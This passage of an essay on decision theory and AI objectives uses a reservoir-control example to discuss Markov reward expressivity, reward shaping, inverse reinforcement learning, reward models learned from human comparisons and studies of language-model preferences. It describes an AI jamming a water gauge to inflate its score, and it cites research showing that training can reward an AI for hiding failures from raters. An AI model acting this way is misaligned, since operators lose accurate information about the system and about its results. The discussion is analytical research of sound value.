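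### Tasks that no reward expresses

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. The hypothesis is usually taken to be about Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest transition.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis on three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of histories. For each kind, they found environments with tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

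Another of their examples has a simple proof, which we can adapt to the reservoir. Suppose each year has a wet season and a dry season, and the state records only the season. To flush out silt, the authority wants the AI to open the gates in exactly one season, and doesn't care which. Let W and w be the discounted rewards for opening and not opening in the wet season, and D and d the same for the dry season. The acceptable policies earn W + d and w + D each year, and the unacceptable ones earn W + D and w + d. Each pair adds up to W + w + D + d, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

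Abel and colleagues drew random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some tasks that no reward could express. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Abel and Ho's overview restates the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always works.

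The silt task can be expressed if the state also records whether the AI has opened the gates this year. A reward machine provides this kind of memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines it as a finite automaton over propositions. It moves between a few internal states according to which propositions are true at each step, and its rewards depend on those states. For the silt task, it could reward the first opening of the year and penalize the second by a larger amount.

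*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) examines how much memory an objective needs when preferences may depend on everything that has happened. It merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, give each future plan the same value, and remain equivalent after any further step. This gives the smallest memory that still lets the agent evaluate plans one step at a time. Under extra conditions, Haskell also splits the memory into one part for the agent's beliefs and another for its tastes.

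### The axiom behind Markov rewards

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. It considers preferences over probability distributions on finite histories of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility. We could then reward each step by how much it changes the utility of the history so far, but computing that reward may require remembering the whole history.

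For a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A mean a transition t followed by a history drawn from A. For every transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

In terms of utility, this says that

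u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Putting t first can shrink or remove the difference between two futures, but can't reverse it. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. Bowling and colleagues also published a formal version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

The silt task violates the fifth axiom. The authority wants the gates shut in the dry season if it opened them in the wet season, and open if it kept them shut. Changing the first step reverses the ranking of what follows, and no γ(t) allows that.

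Some attitudes to risk violate it too. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses another 0 or 1, and dislikes variation in the total. If its dislike is strong enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1, and so it must remember the first number. Adding a running total to the state solves this. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops methods for objectives of this kind, such as keeping a total within a given range.

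Neither a Markov reward nor any other utility on histories can express a limit on the chance of disaster. Suppose the authority wants to supply as much water as possible while keeping the chance of a flood to at most 1%. Plan A supplies 10 units with a 2% chance of a flood, and plan B supplies 4 units with no chance of one. The authority prefers B, because A breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the plan it chooses and a third plan, C, which has the same supply and flood risk as B. Mixing A with C supplies 7 units on average with a 1% chance of a flood, while mixing B with C still supplies 4 units with no chance of one. The authority now prefers the mixture containing A. This violates independence, which preferences must satisfy if they maximize expected utility.

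An objective that always puts safety first satisfies independence but violates continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe one. They prove that two numbers can represent these preferences. The agent first compares options by the probability of avoiding the outcome and uses expected utility only to break ties. Under a mild condition on discounting, one fixed policy is still optimal from every starting state, whereas a problem that imposes a limit may lack such a policy and may require the agent to randomise.

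Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that these objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off. Preventing dam failure probably isn't such a goal. No two gate settings carry exactly the same risk, so the AI would almost never consider the water supply. It would empty the reservoir to reduce the chance of failure from one in a billion to one in two billion.

Completeness also excludes some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that are all comparable with each other. An authority that finds a flooded cemetery and a lost harvest incomparable would still have to rank them. Because Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to any environment, the authority would also have to rank histories that could never occur in its valley. Savage similarly requires preferences about impossible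 acts, though these histories need only be impossible in this particular valley.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Engineers often add rewards for intermediate progress to help a system learn faster. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one way of doing this never changes which policies are optimal. They choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward with

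R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the engineers want to encourage a full reservoir and set Φ(full) = 8 and Φ(low) = 0. The reward for releasing from a full reservoir is now 6 + 0.5 × 0 − 8 = −2.

| State and action | Old reward | New reward | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full, release | 6 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| full, hold | 2 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| low, hold | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
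| low, release | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both values for a full reservoir fall by 8 and the values for a low one stay the same, so the AI makes the same choices. The values shift this way because the amount added for entering a state at one step cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it at the next. Over a whole history, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and this term is the same for every policy.

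The subtraction is essential. If the engineers gave the bonus of 4 for ending a week with a full reservoir but never subtracted anything, holding a full reservoir would be worth 12 and releasing it 11, so the AI would never release the water. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner training for a marathon who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, her best strategy is to keep slowing down so that she can improve again.

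Shaping is also the best reason to treat histories, rather than transitions, as the outcomes. The old reward for releasing from a full reservoir is 6 and the new one is −2, yet the two reward functions express the same objective. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the total reward of every history with the same start, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows subtracting a constant from the utility of every outcome.

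### Learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from someone's behavior. Suppose the AI watches the reservoir's human operator, who always releases water when the reservoir is full and holds it when the reservoir is low. If the operator acts optimally, this behavior shows which action is better in each state but not by how much.

An operator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward function, provided that worse mistakes are rarer. Suppose she chooses by the softmax rule, releasing water from a full reservoir 88% of the time and holding it in a low one 73% of the time. If the AI knows how sensitive she is to differences in value, it can work out that the better action is worth 2 more than the other in the first case and 1 more in the second. But the reward function has four numbers, and these differences put only two constraints on them.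 The other two degrees of freedom are Φ(full) and Φ(low), which can take any value.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that expert behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to continuous states and actions, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed transition probabilities. Preferences between lotteries over histories don't identify the reward much more precisely. Skalse and colleagues prove that they leave undetermined a positive multiplier, any potential that is equal across all starting states, and the rewards for transitions that never occur.

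If the only ambiguity is a potential, we can safely use the learned reward, even in an environment with different transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues found a more dangerous ambiguity when rewards depend on the next state. Suppose the next state also includes the weather, rain has probability 0.5, and the reward for releasing from a full reservoir is 10 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. The average is 6, as before. The operator would behave the same way if the rewards were 2 in rain and 10 in dry weather. But if the chance of rain rises to 0.9, the average reward for releasing is 9.2 under the first reward function and 2.8 under the second. With the other rewards unchanged, the AI should release under the first and hold under the second.

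They prove that there is no limit to how wrong this can go. Wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value. As with Jeffrey-Bolker utilities, it isn't safe to keep the values and replace the probabilities. Watching the operator in several climates would help, because a reward then has to fit her behaviour in all of them.

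### Utilities for an ideal agent

The theory of universal artificial intelligence drops the assumption that the agent can see the state. Its central model, AIXI, considers every environment that a program could simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presents AIXI as a special case of an agent with a utility function over histories. In this case, the utility of a history is the reward at its latest step.

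In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let AIXI maximise other utility functions of its history of actions and observations. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous. Continuity rules out cases like Kosoy's button, where pressing a day later is always better.

Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to handle programs in AIXI that predict a few observations and then produce nothing more. No algorithm can remove all of these programs, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. On one interpretation, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, so the designer must assign utilities to histories that end. On the other, it represents ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter handle ignorance with a Choquet integral, which in this setting assigns the missing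 probability to the worst possible continuation.

The choice can reverse the agent's decision. In their example, action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. If stopping is death and brings no further reward, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth

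2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

So the agent should play safe. If stopping represents ignorance about what follows, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent should choose it.

Under the death interpretation, adding a constant to every reward can now change which action the agent prefers. If we subtract 2 from both rewards, action 1 gives a reward of −1 and action 2 gives 0, so the agent prefers the action that may kill it. A constant added to every reward changes the utility of long histories more than that of short ones, unlike a constant added to the utility of every history.

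Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. The Choquet version has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function and the environment's probabilities from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. That is some mathematical reason to prefer this version, but a designer can't use it to determine how bad it would be for the agent to stop.

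### The gauge and the water

All these utilities still depend only on what the agent does and observes, so they can't register a flood that a stuck gauge conceals.

In the original reservoir problem, the chance of rain is 0.3 and holding the water is worth 5.6. Suppose the AI can also jam the water gauge so that it always reads "normal", which lowers its score by 1. One objective assigns the scores 8, 2 and 0 to gauge readings, and another assigns them to actual water levels.

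| | Scores on readings | Scores on levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, gauge working | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Hold, gauge jammed | 7 | 4.6 |

An AI with the first objective jams the gauge and an AI with the second leaves it alone. As long as the gauge works and neither AI can reach it, the two behave identically, so tests run then can't distinguish them.

The second AI has the same readings as the first but uses them as evidence about the water level, so it doesn't need to see the water directly. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, "the gauge reads normal" and "the level is normal" are separate propositions, and a normal reading is desirable only as far as it indicates a normal level. Suppose the AI holds the water. With a reliable gauge, a normal reading is worth 8. If there is a 10% chance that the gauge has stuck at "normal" by accident, the reading is worth 7.67. If the AI itself has jammed the gauge, the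 reading carries no information and is worth 5.6, the same as before the AI looked.

We can build a reward signal along these lines by rewarding changes in what the AI believes instead of rewarding readings. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does this for reward machines whose propositions the agent can't observe reliably. The machine gives a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the agent receives the rise in its probability of success minus the rise in its probability of failure. If new readings raise the probability that the AI has met its supply target from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of failure stays at 0, the reward is 0.4. Jamming the gauge doesn't raise the probability of success if the AI correctly models what jamming does. If its model treats the gauge as reliable whatever the AI does to it, the AI can again increase its reward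 by jamming the gauge.

An objective about water levels also needs a model that contains water levels, so it is exposed to the ontological crises that an objective about readings avoids. Bowling and colleagues propose computing the reward from the designer's observations instead of the agent's. They call such goals objective, and goals based on the agent's own observations subjective. The designer may see much more than the agent does, and the same five axioms then apply to the designer's histories. But these goals are objective only in a limited sense, because the AI is still rewarded for what the designer sees. If the authority's inspector reads the same gauge, jamming it works just as well, though an inspector who measures the water with a pole is harder to fool.

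## What does a reward learned from human comparisons value?

Developers who train language models (networks that produce text) can't directly measure how good a written answer is, so they often rely on human judgment. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then use the reward model's scores as the reward for training the language model.

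Suppose the water authority wants a language model to advise residents, and someone asks how to keep a cellar dry while the river is rising. Engineers call this question the prompt. The language model writes two responses, one recommending a pump and the other recommending sandbags, and a rater chooses between them. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into the probability that the rater prefers the first response:

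P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

If the pump response scores 3 and the sandbag response scores 1, the probability that the rater chooses the pump is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, the same as the softmax rule gives for two options whose values differ by 2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard way to build a reward model. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the rater's choice. Here it is 0.13 if the rater chose the pump and 2.13 if the rater chose sandbags.

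A reward model's outcome space is therefore the set of prompt-response pairs. Its input is only text and doesn't include the state of the cellar, so the pump response gets the same score whether the pump would run all night or fail within the hour. The raters may well have thought about the cellar, but that affects the score only through their choices between texts.

### Scores that comparisons cannot check

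Let c be any function of the prompt alone, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

because both responses answer the same prompt and c(x) cancels. If we add 10 to both responses about the cellar, they score 13 and 11, and the predicted probability is still 0.88. Raters could compare answers to this question forever without revealing whether the reward model had added 10. In Jeffrey's terms, their comparisons leave open how desirable it is that somebody asked the question.

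This is often harmless. A prompt resembles one of Savage's states because the language model doesn't choose which prompt it gets, and adding the same number to every outcome in one state never changes the ranking of acts. In the original reservoir table, adding 5 to both outcomes in the rain column raises release from 3.8 to 5.3 and hold from 5.6 to 7.1, so the AI still holds the water. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the corresponding result for language models, that r and r′ have the same optimal policy under the usual limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point.

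The added function matters when developers combine reward models, for example by taking the lowest score any model gives, to guard against one model's mistakes. Suppose one reward model gives the pump 3 and sandbags 1, and another gives the pump 0 and sandbags 1. The lowest scores are 0 for the pump and 1 for sandbags, so sandbags win. If the second model had added 10 to both its scores, the lowest scores would be 3 and 1, and the pump would win. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) removes the ambiguity by adding a small penalty during training. The penalty grows with the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero.

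The choice of c, the amount added to every score for a given prompt, also matters when someone compares answers to different prompts. The authority might want to publish its 100 best answers out of thousands, each to a different question. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that, depending on c, prompts can account for any share of the variation in scores from zero to just under one, with no effect on the training objective. Numerical ratings would help, because a model trained to predict a rating of 7 out of 10 would be penalized for adding 10 to it. Raters could also compare answers to different prompts, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the formula allows this, but they would then have to decide whether an excellent answer about watering roses is better than a fair one about flooded cellars.

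A further problem is that c can affect which replies training favors in a conversation. Suppose the language model receives a score for every reply, and two opening replies are equally good. One leads the resident to ask about roses next, and the other leads them to ask about insurance. If the reward model adds 5 to every answer about roses, training will favor the first opening. Because the language model's replies now influence which prompts it gets, c no longer cancels, and nothing subtracts it later as reward shaping would.

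### A rater who is wrong about pumps

Suppose a rater values a dry cellar at 10 and a flooded one at 0. She thinks a pump would work with probability 0.8 and sandbags with probability 0.6, so she values the response recommending the pump at 8 and the one recommending sandbags at 6. But floods often cut the power, and the pump's real chance of working is 0.3. If she knew this, she would value the pump response at 3 and prefer sandbags. The reward model learns from her choices to score the pump response 2 higher, and the language model learns to recommend pumps, which earns high scores even though it usually leaves the cellar flooded.

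To correct this by replacing the rater's beliefs with better forecasts while keeping her values, engineers would have to find out what her values are, but several combinations of values and beliefs could explain her choices.

| What she wants | Her chances for pump, sandbags | How she chooses | Best advice, given the real chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dry cellar (worth 10) | 0.8, 0.6 | usually the better option | sandbags, 6 against 3 |
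| a dry cellar (worth 10) and a pump for its own sake (worth 5) | 0.3, 0.6 | usually the better option | pump, 8 against 6 |
| a flooded cellar (worth 10) | 0.8, 0.6 | usually the worse option | pump, 7 against 4 |

In every row, her values for the options differ by 2, and she picks the pump 88% of the time. The last row is absurd, but it is hard to find anything in the data that excludes it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a bias towards simpler explanations can't rule out the possibility that people act to minimise the satisfaction of their own preferences. The table suggests why. The last row is the first row with her wants and her way of choosing both reversed, and the two reversals add very little complexity.

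Asking the rater how likely she thinks the pump is to work, as Joyce would recommend, excludes the middle row but not the last row, which gives her the same beliefs as the first. To exclude the last row, engineers have to assume that people usually choose what they think is better. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the comparisons.

Raters also differ. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' judgments but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that with hidden context, standard training ranks responses by a voting rule, the Borda count, instead of by their average value. Suppose 70% of raters live on a hill and 30% by the river. One response recommends opening the cellar drain, which is worth 6 on the hill and 0 by the river. Another recommends blocking it, which is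 worth 5 on the hill and 8 by the river. Blocking is better on average, by 5.9 to 4.2. But if each rater picks the advice that suits their own house, opening wins 70% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues studied what happens when raters see only part of what an AI does. They found that, because raters can judge only what they see, training can reward the AI for hiding its failures or for spending effort on making a good impression.

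*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who see everything but attend to only part of it, and fall back on a default, such as preferring concise answers, for the rest. Suppose a rater who thought carefully would value a thorough response 1 more than a short one. A hurried rater registers only 0.3 of that difference, and their default adds 0.8 to the short response. The short response then leads by 0.5 and wins 62% of the time. An attentive rater who valued the short response 0.5 more would produce the same data. The paper shows that, without further assumptions, comparisons can't separate what raters value from what they attend to and what they do by default.

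Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one response's lead over another in score is the natural logarithm of its odds of winning. Scores can reproduce a set of comparisons exactly if and only if these leads add up to zero around every cycle. For example, if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2 and win 88% of the time. If A beats C only 62% of the time, no scores fit, and the best approximation may rank responses differently than raters would after careful thought. A consistent preference for short answers can also meet this condition, so meeting it doesn't show that the scores match raters' careful judgment.

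### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers have also asked language models themselves to compare sentences about the world. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 sentences describing outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models had to answer "A" or "B".

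This is close to Jeffrey's set-up because the options are propositions. "Ten people are rescued from a flood" implies that there was a flood, so it may be worse news than an ordinary day. A model can therefore rank it low without placing a low value on the ten people.

Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times and in both orders. Some models answered "A" in either order when they had no clear preference, and averaging the two orders turns this into a 50–50 split. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

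P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1) = 0.84. Since there are about 125,000 pairs of outcomes, the researchers used an algorithm that mostly picks pairs with similar estimated utilities and few earlier comparisons.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

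The most widely discussed results were exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, and calculated how many lives in one country matched one life in another. They reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the curve is logarithmic, these ratios are very sensitive to differences in b. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b gives a rate of ten to one, and a difference of 1.3 gives 3.7 to one.

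### Has anyone tested Averaging?

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models value uncertain prospects by their expected utility. Some prospects were lotteries with stated chances, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Others left the model to judge the chances. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should equal the average utility of a win by each possible candidate, weighted by probability. This is Jeffrey's formula, with the candidates as the partition. In both tests the average error was smaller for more capable models. Where the chances were unstated, the error's correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.68.

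The election example comes close to testing Bolker's Averaging axiom, which requires the value of "one or the other" to lie between the values of its two parts. But a small error doesn't establish that the axiom holds. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win, and the model values their victories at 3 and 1. If it values "one of them wins" at 2.2, it is off from the average of 2 by 0.2 but satisfies the axiom. If it values the victories at 2.1 and 1.9, a value of 2.2 is off by the same amount but violates the axiom because it is higher than both.

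No published study seems to have tested Averaging directly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests completeness, transitivity and similar conditions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests beliefs, checking whether models give consistent probabilities to related events.

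A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could ask a model to compare X with Y, and then each of them with "X or Y happens, and you don't know which". They would not need to estimate any probabilities, so bad estimates couldn't explain a failure. The wording would need care, because a model might treat "you receive a kayak or a horse" as an offer to choose, which is worth at least as much as the better of the two.

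### Does rewording an outcome change its value?

If the models value propositions, they should assign the same utility to two sentences that describe the same situation. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the punctuation and spelling, rephrasing the question, relabelling the options and placing the questions inside long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated throughout. But when outcomes differ as much as a kayak and an asteroid impact, the correlation can stay high even if the utilities of similarly valued outcomes change a lot relative to one another, and the exchange rates depend on those differences.

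Later studies have mostly found that paraphrasing has little effect. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave three models medical dilemmas and reworded the phrases describing what was at stake, changing up to all of the words. The models' decisions flipped much more often only when the changes reversed the meaning, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) studied preferences about countries and found that paraphrasing produced a significant shift in 10% of its tests, compared with 37% for changes in the model's deployment context.

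Changing the question can matter much more. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that seemingly unimportant changes to the questions could radically alter a model's preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) retested GPT-4o's preferences about lives in the 11 countries from the exchange-rate study. The model again ranked some countries above others when it had to favor one side on a four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when the scale had a fifth, neutral point.

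This undermines the claim that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, but it doesn't prove the model is indifferent. A person with a slight bias might choose the neutral answer when it is available and reveal the bias when it isn't. Developers may also have trained the model to say that all lives are equal. Either way, the measured utility depends on the question and the setting as well as the outcome. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them, found a preference for well-written prompts, which is a preference about the text itself.

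Another approach is to change an outcome and check whether its value changes in the right direction. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests this with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, each written in seven versions from least to most attractive. When the models compared the versions directly, they agreed with this order 97% of the time. They then compared each version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one, but on average this held throughout only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences.

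The measure is strict because one small dip counts as a failure, even if the sequence rises overall, as most did. It can also be too lenient, because a model that ignores the differences produces a flat sequence and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1%, but its sequences were notably flat. Coherence did not increase with model size. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that coherence does rise with capability, so the result may depend on how researchers measure coherence.

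Even a coherent utility might have no influence on a model's behavior outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models, which was not told the outcome, chose the entries written for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

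The panel preferred entries written after a plea for effort 76.8% of the time, so it could recognise better work. The models also responded to consequences, writing worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. But their experiment tested the quality of writing. An AI that runs a reservoir would have to choose between outcomes, which is closer to what the questionnaire measures.

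### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even perfectly measured preferences would be the wrong thing to align an AI with. They reject four assumptions that they find throughout the field:

- People act roughly so as to maximise a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility.
- An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
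- An AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Their main objection to the first is that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, often using concepts such as "prudent" or "cruel" that both describe and evaluate. A rater may prefer sandbags because they are the prudent choice when the power could fail. The reward model is trained on the choice but not the reason, so it has no basis for changing its score if the resident owns a backup battery. People may also hold values that they can't weigh against each other, which a single score can't represent. Preferences also vary with context and change over time, sometimes because of what an AI has told people.

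Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. Residents might agree that a flood adviser must warn about electricity in wet cellars and admit when it is unsure. A rater's mistaken faith in pumps would then matter less, because the standard requires good advice whether or not she recognises it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

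A defender of preferences can reply that the authority would still have to train the adviser to meet these standards, probably by asking raters which of two responses meets them better and fitting a reward model to the answers. The reward model would still score text, and the raters could still be wrong about pumps. Standards set by negotiation would also depend on preferences, since a negotiation is one way of combining what people want. Mazeika and colleagues tried something similar, and the result was still a set of preferences between outcomes. They trained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%.

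The reply shows that standards don't replace comparison, but they could still make a difference. "Which response do you prefer?" and "Which response would a competent flood adviser give?" are different questions, and evidence about pumps is directly relevant to the second. The defender has a stronger case when standards conflict, for example when a frank warning might cause panic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow an AI to have preferences that are coherent only locally and that no single utility function represents. That may be enough for an adviser that answers one question at a time. But the AI that controls the gates has to release the water or hold it every night, even when its standards favor neither.

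## Can a framework represent values nobody has conceived yet?

The reservoir AI doesn't know whether it will rain tonight, but its table has a column for rain with a probability of 0.3. Suppose that if the AI kept holding the water, the shallow end of the reservoir would turn into a wetland, and that neither the AI nor anyone at the authority has thought of this. The AI has no proposition about wetlands, so it can't assign one a value or a probability, not even a probability of zero. Philosophers call such an agent unaware of the possibility, and say that its awareness grows when it first considers it.

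Ordinary learning can't make an AI aware of new possibilities. When the AI learns that the sky is cloudy, it discards the possibilities in which the sky is clear and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1. This rule, conditionalisation, is the core of Bayesian theories of learning. It can't raise a probability from zero or add a possibility that the AI never represented. An AI that discovers the wetland therefore needs another rule for updating its probabilities, and its objective needs a value for the wetland.

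### Making room in Savage's theory

Savage took the states and outcomes as given. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the states from the acts and outcomes that the agent knows about. A state specifies which outcome each available act would lead to, so two acts and three outcomes give 3² = 9 conceivable states. The reservoir AI treats only two of these as possible, the rain and dry weather in its original table.

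If the AI discovers a fourth outcome, the wetland, there are 4² = 16 conceivable states. Suppose it thinks that one of the seven new ones is possible, the state in which releasing leads to a drought and holding leads to a wetland. Karni and Vierø assume that the agent satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility both before and after the discovery, and they add two axioms to connect its old preferences with its new ones:

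- The agent ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as it did before.
- If two acts have the same results in every new state, the agent ranks them as it would have ranked them before the discovery.

They prove that the old outcomes then keep their utilities and the old states keep the ratios between their probabilities. If the new state gets a probability of 0.2, the other 0.8 is divided between rain and ordinary dry weather in the old ratio of 3 to 7.

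| | Rain | Dry, no wetland | Dry, wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.3 | 0.7 | none |
| Probability after | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| Release | normal level: 8 | drought: 2 | drought: 2 |
| Hold | flood: 0 | normal level: 8 | wetland: w |

Releasing is now worth 3.44 and holding is worth 4.48 + 0.2w, so the AI should hold unless a wetland is worth less than −5.2. Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism because it adds states and scales down the probabilities of the existing ones, which is the opposite of conditionalisation.

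The same rule applies to two other kinds of discovery. If engineers add a half-open gate setting, a state must also specify what that setting would lead to. Each of the original nine states then splits into three, and the probabilities of the resulting groups keep their old ratios. The agent may also discover a link between a known act and a known outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but gave zero probability to the bowls causing the disease. After such a discovery, a state with probability zero gets a positive probability, and the probabilities of the other states shrink in proportion. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allowed for discoveries that also rule out states the agent had thought possible.

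The theory doesn't determine the 0.2 or the value of w. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's first probabilities either, and that in both cases we can derive the missing numbers from the agent's preferences. This is a fair defence of the theory as a description of agents, but those are the agent's preferences after the discovery, so an AI that has to set its gates beforehand can't use them. The agent must also rank every assignment of lotteries to states, so the complaints about Savage's impossible acts still apply.

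### None of the above

An agent in this model always believes that its current list of outcomes is complete, however often it has been wrong. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) drops that assumption by adding an outcome called "none of the above". The AI can then give a probability of 0.2 to the state in which holding the water leads to something it has never thought of.

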